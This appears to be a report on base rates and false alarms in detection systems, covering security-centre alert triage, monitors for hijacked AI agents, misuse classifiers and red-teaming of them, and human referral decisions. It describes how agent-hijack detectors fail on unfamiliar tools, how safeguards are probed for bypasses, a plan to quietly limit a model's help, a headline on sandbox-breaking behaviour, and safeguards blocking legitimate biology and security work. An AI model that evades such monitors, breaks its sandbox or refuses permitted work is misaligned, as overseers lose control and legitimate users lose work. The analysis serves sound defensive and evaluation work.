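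The Illinois centre has a team of nine. Late in the study period it received about 25,000 network alerts a day, and software blocked the source of 45% of them. That left almost 14,000, or about 1,500 per person, far more than anyone could investigate.

The break-in of November 2021 shows how this affects the response. The intruder got into the database server at 3:42 a.m. without setting off an alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines, and about 1,100 more followed. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. Yang and colleagues note that the attack might have been hard to detect at all if the intruder had stayed quiet after getting in.

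Even a correct alarm that reaches the right people can fail to stop an attack. In 2013 a new detector at the American retailer Target identified malware that was stealing customers' card data. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to colleagues in Minneapolis, but nobody there acted on it.

Analysts are fairly good judges of the alarms they do examine. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification, which makes it hard to check their decisions or train software to reproduce them.

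### Language models that sort alerts

Several groups have tested whether language models could do the initial review of each alert, but analysts have tended to use the models for simpler jobs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites a study of 45 analysts who had access to GPT-4 for ten months. The analysts mainly asked it to explain commands and to write or edit text.

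In Canale's simulation, language models dismissed about 90% of false alarms. They also dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected, so those attacks never reached an analyst. A fixed rule that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, combined with better grouping, prevented nearly all of these losses. In the first three simulated worlds Canale tried, Google's Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing a detected attack. In three new worlds, it lost four of 128 detected attacks.

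Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave language models 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack and let them search the logs. Five common ways of organising the investigation missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. The models often closed an alert because a search had found nothing, although they might have searched for the wrong thing. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. One such method corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

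The researchers then built a system in which one model challenges each proposed decision and another judges the dispute. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The published scores imply that about 1.2% of the harmless alerts were sent on and that the likelihood ratio was about 80. Precision was about 95% in a test where 18% of the alerts came from the attack. At 0.01%, the share of alerts linked to successful attacks in Illinois, precision would be about 0.8%.

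The test was also easier than it looks, because two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Forwarding only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Only two alerts came from the most dangerous step, when the attacker gained administrator rights, so the test can't show how well the system detects it.

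Other results are less impressive when expressed as likelihood ratios. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports an agent that recognised 97.1% of true attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, a ratio of 3.7. Its estimates for experienced human analysts under time pressure imply a ratio of roughly 3 to 4.5.

Small samples add uncertainty. In one test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 30 false alarms, but a perfect score on 30 cases is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 10%.

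### Detectors for hijacked AI agents

AI agents give security teams more activity to monitor. In the October 2026 study by Abbasi and colleagues, a detector with a high AUC would still raise 12 false alarms for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. This problem rarely shows up in published evaluations. In the 11 that the researchers audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none varied that share.

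The study also tested what happens when an agent uses tools that the detector did not encounter in training. This matters because companies keep connecting their agents to new services. The researchers hid a growing share of the tool names from three detectors:

| Detector | AUC, all tools familiar | AUC, no tools familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
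|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only, such as the number of steps | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The best detector became the worst, and the rankings began to reverse when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. With a 74% false-positive rate and a 2% attack rate, fewer than 3% of alerts would be real attacks, even if the detector caught every attack.

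The sequence detector represents every unfamiliar tool with the same placeholder. This placeholder never appeared in training, so the detector had not learned how to score it, and the scores of harmless sessions rose. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely solved this. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, although the AUC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, did better than chance when tested on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo. The detector that used behaviour and tool counts flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, a likelihood ratio of 1, so its alarms gave no information about whether a session had been hijacked.

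One cause may be that the detectors had learned how each benchmark was made. A detector that read the full text of the sessions scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, where the word "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions but only 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in nearly every hijacked session and in no harmless one, a consistency that real attackers would not show.

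AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did better on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With an open Llama model, it had an AUC of 0.930 but flagged 17% of harmless sessions, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo, so its results there may be optimistic.

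The study covers only one pair of benchmarks and mostly simple detectors, and nobody knows what share of real sessions attackers hijack. The study is still strong evidence that a company should test a detector on its own agents before relying on it.

### From common attacks to a catastrophic one

Security teams have much more evidence to learn from than BioWatch, which has never had a known attack to study. The Illinois centre has reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, and teams can hire people to attack their own networks. They also learn quickly from false alarms. At the company that Vermeer and colleagues studied, developers typically updated a rule within 13 days of a false-positive incident.

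But most of this feedback concerns ordinary attacks. An attack that shut down a power grid or a hospital system would be as rare in these records as an anthrax release is in BioWatch's. The attackers would also adapt to avoid detection, unlike the soil bacteria in BioWatch's tests. A capable intruder can buy commercial detection software, study its signatures and change an attack until it no longer matches any of them.

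Detectors do much worse on attacks their designers did not anticipate. In the signature tests Axelsson reviewed, sensitivity fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. Canale wrote ten new attack types after tuning the simulated system's rules. The rules found 85% of the familiar types but only 22% of the new ones, and the detection rate of the best risk-scoring method fell from 97% to 30%.

Detectors might catch even an unusual attack, because it may begin with common steps. Stolen passwords were the most common way into the Illinois network, and someone planning a catastrophe might well use them too. A long attack also gives a detector several chances. If it has an independent 30% chance of catching each of five steps, it will catch at least one 83% of the time. In Canale's simulation, a detector that spread risk scores between linked accounts and machines, without the exceptions, found 98% of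 the attacks that crossed several parts of the company and 65% of those confined to one.

The chances of detecting an intruder at each step are probably not independent, since an intruder who knows how to avoid detection at one step can probably do so at the next. Four of the 11 recent successful attacks in Illinois could not be detected from network alerts, and those were not catastrophic.

A team can measure a detector's false-positive rate on its own network, but high sensitivity to common attacks is weak evidence that the detector would catch a rare attack by a skilled attacker. The most destructive stage of an attack may be easy to detect, for instance when thousands of machines start erasing their disks, but by then an alarm can do little to prevent the damage.

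## Detecting people who misuse AI models

AI developers have to watch for dangerous users, such as someone who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A developer can examine every request, which gives it far more information than a laboratory gets from an air filter. But it usually doesn't know who is asking or why, and a student, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may all send the same question.

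### From request to referral

Running a powerful classifier on every exchange would take a lot of computing power, so developers use a lighter check first and examine suspicious exchanges more closely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

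The first check is a probe. As a language model reads a request and writes its answer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe is a very small classifier that turns these numbers into a running score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized model would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. They smooth the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't raise an alarm.

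If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the request together with the answer so far. This classifier is a language model trained on examples that follow a written set of rules, called a constitution. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and stops answering if the result is too high.

Other developers use similar arrangements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first tier of OpenAI's biology monitor checks only whether content is about biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines the content that is. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also discusses probes as misuse classifiers that need little compute. Alfano, Stein and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) that developers often pair a probe with a full language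 model because a probe alone tends to be less accurate.

No single developer has published every step, but together their accounts suggest this sequence:

| Stage | What it examines | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's activations, token by token | Whether a stronger classifier should look |
| Second classifier | The text of the request and the answer | Whether the exchange breaks the rules |
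| Automatic response | The subject of the flagged request | Whether to refuse or to pass the request to a weaker model |
| Account review | Flagged conversations, read by a person | Whether to ban the user |
| Referral | Signs that the user plans real violence | Whether to tell the police |

Anthropic's strongest public models mostly reroute flagged requests instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A user whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

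When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it told users whenever this happened, except that it planned to limit the model's help with developing frontier AI without telling them. Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after strong criticism, according to thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Hidden interventions are bad for the detector as well as its users, because people who don't know they triggered an alarm can't report that it was false.

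Some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It also uses these records to find false positives. Under a newer arrangement for business customers, the data stay on the customer's own systems and, by default, the customer's staff do any human review. They are more likely than Anthropic to know, for example, that a flagged employee is working on a vaccine, but they may also be less willing to suspect a colleague.

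### Flag rates on real traffic

Anthropic ran the system for Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. About one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe sent on had a final score high enough to be flagged.

This 0.05% is the share of queries the system flagged, not its false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, which is what it would be if every flag was wrong. Precision is almost completely unknown, because Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged queries were misuse.

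The paper compares this rate with 0.38% for the first version of the system, published in 2025. But it also reports a rate of 0.073% for a version of that older design, so the new design explains little of the fall from 0.38%. The new design's clearest advantage is that it needs only about a thirtieth of the older design's computing power.

False-positive rates can be much higher for particular groups of users than the average over all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder test written for specialists. These questions are hard negatives, and a working chemist would send many like them. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while stopping the same share of attacks, so the problem may shrink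 somewhat as classifiers improve.

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic's early data. This figure isn't comparable to the earlier system's 0.05%. A session can contain many queries, and the Fable classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity, while the earlier system screened only for help with a few kinds of weapon.

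Alfano and colleagues, who work for the AI developer Reflection AI, built a probe to detect misuse in cybersecurity and report how often it flagged sessions they had identified as harmless. In a test set that drew partly on real use, it flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. At the same threshold, it flagged only 0.56% of a separate collection of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

| Safeguard | Cases | Kind of data | Share flagged |
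|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 version | All queries | Real traffic | 0.38% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 version | General chemistry questions | Test set | 1.50% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 version | Specialist chemistry questions | Test set | 26.05% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 version | All queries | Real traffic | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at launch | All sessions | Real traffic | Under 5% |
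| Reflection AI's cyber probe | Harmless sessions, some close to misuse | Test set | 5.44% |
| Reflection AI's cyber probe | Ordinary coding sessions | Test set | 0.56% |

None of the figures from real traffic separates misuse from harmless requests, and the figures that do separate them come from test sets.

### What a fall in false alarms can mean

Anthropic has announced several large reductions in diversions since Fable 5's launch. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it described August's 85% cut in biology diversions more narrowly, as 85% fewer alarms on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters to virologists because the system still diverts their questions.

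Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the fall came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to help people find software vulnerabilities, but not write programs that exploit them. Flagging a request to find a vulnerability was previously a correct detection under the company's policy. The change is a reasonable way to stop bothering defenders, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Similarly, BioWatch's *Brucella* alarms ended because laboratories stopped running the test.

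In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. A drop in alarms can't show whether the safeguards still catch as much misuse, just as two years without an alarm couldn't show whether BioWatch would detect an attack. Checking Anthropic's claim therefore requires separate tests of detection.

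### Detection rates come from tests

Developers can't calculate sensitivity on real traffic because they don't know how many dangerous users they missed. They rely instead on collections of harmful requests and on people they pay to attack the safeguards.

Reflection AI's probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in its test sessions, with a false-positive rate of 5.44%. These figures can't be combined into a likelihood ratio, because the first counts passages and the second counts whole sessions. Another of the company's tests measured both rates on single requests, using 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless ones. At a stricter threshold, the probe flagged 67.6% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 34. If one user in ten million were planning an attack, a flag from a detector with that ratio would raise the probability that the flagged user was planning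 one to about one in 300,000.

In the same test, a general-purpose language model, Kimi K3, caught fewer harmful requests (57.6%) but flagged only 0.13% of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio of about 440 would make it a much better detector for rare events, but that estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one flagged request out of 750. The probe did better than Kimi K3 on long sessions like those in the probe's training data.

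The long-session results may overstate how well the probe works. A language model labelled the passages, and Alfano and colleagues left out any for which it did not reach a definite answer. Real traffic includes many requests whose purpose is unclear, and a deployed detector has to score those too.

Anthropic's evidence has similar limits. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked a known technique for bypassing the safeguards in over 99% of cases. This figure measures sensitivity to only one technique. According to the system card for Fable 5, the safety report published with the model, Fable performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as the weaker model that takes over flagged requests. This suggests that the classifiers caught most of the test tasks, but the tests of this kind that Anthropic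 described at launch did not include attempts to evade detection.

Attempts to defeat the system for Sonnet 4.5 give a better idea of how it would cope with a determined user. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. Against the older design, they had found 13 in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. But a single discovery is statistically compatible with a true rate more than five times as high, which would be worse than the older design's. The result also measures how hard the safeguards are to defeat, not the share of real plotters they would catch.

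### A billion users a week

Suppose a developer has a billion weekly users and wants a person to review every account its system flags. The system catches 90% of real plotters and flags one in 100,000 harmless users each week, a far lower false alarm rate than any in the table of published figures.

| Real plotters in a week | Plotters flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
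|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% |

The developer gets about 10,000 false flags a week, regardless of how many plotters there are. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or the working week of more than 60 people. With 100 plotters, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11 million for half of the flags to be correct.

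A flag rate that works well for refusing individual requests can be far too high for reviewing accounts. At the flag rate of 0.05% of queries, if all the flags were wrong and fell at random, a person who sends 20 queries a week would have about a 1% chance of being flagged at least once that week. Among a billion such users, about 10 million would be flagged every week. Most would lose little if the system refused a single query or sent it to a weaker model, but no company could have its staff review 10 million accounts a week. A developer therefore needs much stronger evidence to review an account than to refuse a request automatically.

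Errors aren't really random, because people tend to ask about the same subjects from week to week. If errors were random, the system in the table would wrongly flag about 520,000 different people in a year. At the other extreme, it would wrongly flag the same 10,000 people every week, perhaps microbiologists and crime novelists. Reviewers could learn to recognise these people and clear them quickly, but they might also stop looking carefully at the group whose members have the most relevant skills.

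### Why one benchmark rejects F1 scores

Machine-learning papers often summarise a detector with its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 6,200 artificial records of AI agents at work, released in October. In some of them a user leads the agent towards a harmful goal, and in others an outsider hijacks it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi decided against using the F1 score. That score depends on precision, which varies with how common harmful cases are, and such cases are far more common in a benchmark than in real use.

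A detector's precision and F1 score fall sharply when misuse is rare. For example, a detector that catches 95% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 90% and an F1 score of 0.93 if half the cases are harmful. If one case in 100,000 is harmful, the same detector has a precision of about 0.01% and an F1 score of about 0.0002.

Pramod and colleagues fix the share of harmless cases that detectors may flag, then compare how many harmful ones each catches. A developer scores a large sample of harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the score that only the permitted share reach. This requires no estimate of how common misuse is. The permitted share depends on how many alarms staff can investigate. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, limiting false alarms in practice limits the total number of alarms.

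The principle suits rare threats, but the benchmark's limit is too loose for them. It allows a detector to flag up to 10% of harmless cases, which would be 100 million people a week in the billion-user example. A developer able to review 10,000 accounts a week would need a limit 10,000 times stricter, or 0.001%. Pramod and colleagues cite earlier research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems that used a limit of 2%, which is still far too loose for this purpose.

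A detector that does well with a 10% limit on false alarms may have no usable threshold at a stricter limit. The benchmark's detectors score suspicion from 1 to 10, and some give the highest score to many harmless cases. No threshold can separate those cases from the harmful ones that also score 10. On the hijacking records, one detector flagged at least 63% of harmless cases at every threshold that flagged anything.

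The benchmark's false positive rates also depend on what counts as misuse. With most of the language models tested, its detectors flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which a user asked for something harmful and the AI refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the AI did nothing harmful. That is right for a system that interrupts harmful actions, but a developer trying to find dangerous people would want to know about a serious request for help with an attack even if the model had refused it.

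### The complaint from biologists and security testers

The people most likely to trigger these safeguards by mistake do legitimate work on dangerous subjects. Fable 5's launch drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers because the system rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions were rerouted, but CovertSwarm, a company that tests other organisations' security, replied in *Claude Fable 5* that for anyone doing security work, "that 5% is the job". CovertSwarm has a commercial interest in looser rules, but it is right that a low overall rate can include a very high rate for one group. If security testers account for 1% of sessions and the system reroutes every one of them, they add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

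The safeguards also affected independent tests of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. If the testers marked every blocked question as wrong, this drop would mean the safeguards blocked about four questions in ten.

Anthropic accepts blocking legitimate work because it considers the possible harm from misuse in biology catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also doubts that any classifier could separate all good requests from bad ones by their content. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic notes that someone with harmful aims can present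 dangerous work as similar research.

Caution is easier to justify for some subjects than for others. Few people lose much if a weaker model explains their blood test results, but diverting these questions also achieves little, and the August update let most of them through. Professional virology is harder because the legitimate work is valuable and misuse is dangerous. A better text classifier would help only if legitimate and harmful requests differed in their text. Otherwise, the developer needs to know something about the person making the request.

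### How vetting changes the base rate

Anthropic responds by vetting professionals and giving them a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security teams can apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* by Liu, a user who enrolled in the program.

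Vetting helps the people who are admitted, and it also changes the base rate of misuse both among them and among everyone else. In an invented example, 100,000 people a week ask professional-level questions about viruses, and ten of them are planning an attack. The developer vets and admits 90,000 of these people, including one plotter by mistake.

| Group | People | Plotters | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
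| Everyone, before vetting | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vetted users | 90,000 | 1 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Everyone else | 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |

With most of the harmless experts gone from the public model, an expert-level question there is more suspicious. If the classifier has a likelihood ratio of 34, the chance that a flagged person in this group is a plotter rises from 0.3% to about 3%. The developer would have far fewer harmless people to investigate for each plotter it found, even though the classifier is no better.

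The one plotter among the vetted users is a more serious problem. The base rate among vetted users is very low, so nearly every alarm would be false, and reviewers would have good reason to trust the user. The plotter also has access to capabilities that the public model lacks. Vetting can therefore reduce the number of dangerous users and still leave a large share of the risk with the few who get through. Anthropic keeps some protection in place. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos models require 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring by default, with the same alternative for business customers.

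So far, vetting has probably changed the base rates much less than in the example. In August, Anthropic was still blocking professional biology on Fable and had only just enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme. In September, only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. The company has since expanded both programmes, but a biologist who can't join or hasn't applied still looks the same as a plotter who was turned away.

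### The Tumbler Ridge account

AI developers sometimes have to decide whether to report a user to the police. Canadian police said an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without contacting the police.

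OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which the company required for a referral at the time.

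OpenAI staff debated whether to contact the police about a suspected Canadian shooter's chats, which described gun violence, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). The company told 1130 NewsRadio that its threshold for contacting police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the suspect's account, so a reviewer in June 2025 could reasonably have concluded that violence was not imminent.

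In this case, the classifier and the first human judgement both worked, but the last stage, the decision to refer, failed. A published detection rate for the classifier alone would have counted the account as a success, but only the sensitivity of the whole sequence, including that decision, mattered for the people of Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers now allow that a user may be close to violence without having discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it under the new criteria. The company had begun revising the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter. O'Leary doesn't say whether reviewers went back to accounts they had already banned.

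The new rule should lead OpenAI to refer more people to the police who would go on to attack someone, but it will also refer more people who would not. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts a year for similar content and one of the owners later commits a serious attack. If OpenAI referred all 1,000 owners, the police would investigate 999 people who were not going to attack anyone. Some would be writers or people in distress, and a police visit could do them real harm, though others might need help that a visit could bring. The real numbers may be very different. O'Leary's letter doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI bans for violent content, how many it refers or how many fall just short of the threshold, so outsiders can't judge whether the old threshold was unreasonable or the new one is better.

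A ban can also stop the developer from seeing what a dangerous user does next. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but it missed the suspect's second account. The company found that account only after the suspect's name became public, and then reported it to the police.

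## Confirming an alarm with a second test

An alarm about a very rare threat is probably false, but it is a good reason to run another test. Anthropic's safeguards, for example, pass suspicious exchanges from a light probe to a stronger classifier. The second test can be slower and more expensive because it examines only the cases that set off an alarm. Real threats are also much more common among those cases than among all the cases the first test examined.

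Suppose that one case in a million is a threat, and that two tests each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.09%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Among 100 million cases, 100 are threats. The first test flags 90 of them and about 90,000 harmless cases, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, it flags 90% of the 90 threats and 0.09% of the 90,000 false alarms. Each comes to 81, so half of the confirmed alarms are real.

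In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply:

final odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio

Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by 1,000 twice gives almost exactly even odds.

### How shared errors undo the gain

The two tests' errors are independent in the sense needed here if a harmless case that sets off the first test is no more likely than any other harmless case to set off the second. Otherwise, the second test's ratio measured on ordinary cases is misleading, because the test will be used only on cases that have already set off the first. The table continues the example.

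| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second also flags | False alarms left | Second test's likelihood ratio | Confirmed alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (independent errors) | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 1% | 900 | 90 | 1 in 12 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9 | 1 in 112 |
| 50% | 45,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 557 |

If the second test also flags half of the false alarms, its likelihood ratio is at most 2, even if it never misses a threat. The final odds of a real threat are then about 1 to 500, hardly better than after one test.

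Until 2012, BioWatch's screening and verification tests came from the same source and could both react to the same harmless relative of the tularemia bacterium, so the second test could confirm a false alarm.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. For two tests with false-positive rates f₁ and f₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, it is:

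share of harmless cases that both flag = f₁ × f₂ + ρ × √(f₁(1 − f₁)) × √(f₂(1 − f₂))

When false alarms are rare, even a tiny correlation between the two tests' errors matters. If each test has a false alarm rate of 0.09% and the correlation is 0.01, both tests give a false alarm together about 12 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. When the two rates are equal and very low, the second test's likelihood ratio can't be much above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

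### Requiring every test or accepting any

Requiring a second test to confirm an alarm reduces sensitivity. If two independent tests each catch 90% of threats, both catch only 81%, so the share missed rises from 10% to 19%. An operator who can't accept that many misses could act on an alarm from either test, or run three tests and act when at least two are positive. The table shows how each rule performs on the same 100 million cases, assuming independent errors.

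| Rule | Threats caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 90,000 | 0.1% |
| Both of two tests | 81 | 81 | 50% |
| Either of two tests | 99 | 180,000 | 0.06% |
| At least two of three tests | 97 | 243 | 29% |

The two-of-three rule looks best, but it requires running two tests on all 100 million cases and a third on the 180,000 or so where they disagree. That may be practical for software but not for laboratory cultures or interviews. Accepting an alarm from either of two tests makes sense mainly when responding to a false alarm takes few resources, and it helps only if the tests miss different threats. If both miss the same ten, the system catches 90 whether it requires both tests to agree or accepts either one.

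Confirmation also takes time. DHS estimates that BioWatch's slowest results arrive about 12 hours before many anthrax victims become critically ill, so a further test that took a day would come too late for them.

### Waiting for more alarms

Another way to confirm an alarm is to keep watching with the same detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses how long a security team should wait before acting on an alarm about a user. Waiting brings in more evidence but also gives a real intruder more time.

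In an invented example, one user in 10,000 is an intruder. In any given hour, the detector raises an alarm on 50% of intruders and 1% of normal users. If the hours are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds that the user is an intruder by 50, and each quiet hour roughly halves them. One alarm brings the odds to about 1 to 200, two in a row to 1 to 4, and three in a row to about 12 to 1. But if the three alarms are spread over ten hours, the seven quiet hours bring the odds down to about 1 to 10, so a rule that flags every user after three alarms would treat users with very different odds the same way.

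The paper derives the waiting time that minimizes expected cost over the current and future periods. Because that policy is hard to implement, the paper also tests a "myopic" one, which considers only the current period's cost. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best one and did better than several common rules, including acting after a fixed number of alarms. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) considers the detector's settings together with the waiting time. The two choices affect each other, because a team that waits for several alarms can set a lower threshold for each.

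Waiting for more evidence helps only if a real threat keeps producing it and harmless causes don't. A single release of anthrax may never produce a second reading. An employee with an unusual job may set off the same rule every day, just as one laboratory contaminant kept reappearing in sewage data.

### Where to find independent evidence

The best confirming evidence is evidence that the cause of a false alarm would be unlikely to produce. For a positive DNA test on an air filter, this suggests a rough ranking, strongest first.

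| Evidence | False alarms it can rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a laboratory-confirmed infection | Nearly all, since contamination and harmless relatives don't cause the disease | Comes days late, and some infections are natural |
| A different physical signal, such as growing the organism from the filter | Those caused by dead bacteria or stray DNA | Slow, and the organism may live there naturally |
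| Intelligence about a planned attack | Those caused by laboratory errors | Rarely available, and its absence proves little |
| Interviews with laboratory staff or people near the sensor | Those with a known local source | People may not know the source, or may lie |
| The same test in a different laboratory | Those caused by contamination or mishandling in the first laboratory | Reacts to the same harmless relatives |

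The ranking changes when the doubt is about a person's intentions. Analyzing a chatbot request again may only confirm that it is about viruses, while an interview or a call to the person's employer may reveal why they asked.

Any of these sources becomes less independent if the people interpreting it know about the alarm. An intelligence analyst who has heard about a positive anthrax test may see a threat in a vague message that would otherwise have seemed unimportant.

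### How DNA suppliers check their customers

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders with two very different tests. Their customers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and diagnostics, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus. Software compares each order with the sequences of listed pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a person reviews it and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. The US government's voluntary 2010 guidance calls for this follow-up whenever there is a red flag, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

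The cheaper test comes first. In synthetic nucleic acid screening, this is the sequence check, which costs £0.53 per flagged order, compared with £73 for the customer check, according to figures cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026).

Suppliers flag about 5% of orders, and reviewing one can take several hours, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. Better software can lower that share. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that removes from its list of hazards any sequences also found in harmless organisms. In a test on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made, SecureDNA flagged 0.91% of genes and would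 have refused 0.41% unless the customer had authorisation.

Baum and colleagues found no random false alarms. The software flagged none of the DNA that customers had ordered for storing data, and every gene it would have refused was closely related to a listed hazard. But the orders came from ordinary customers, so most or all of the flags were probably false alarms in the sense that the customers intended no misuse.

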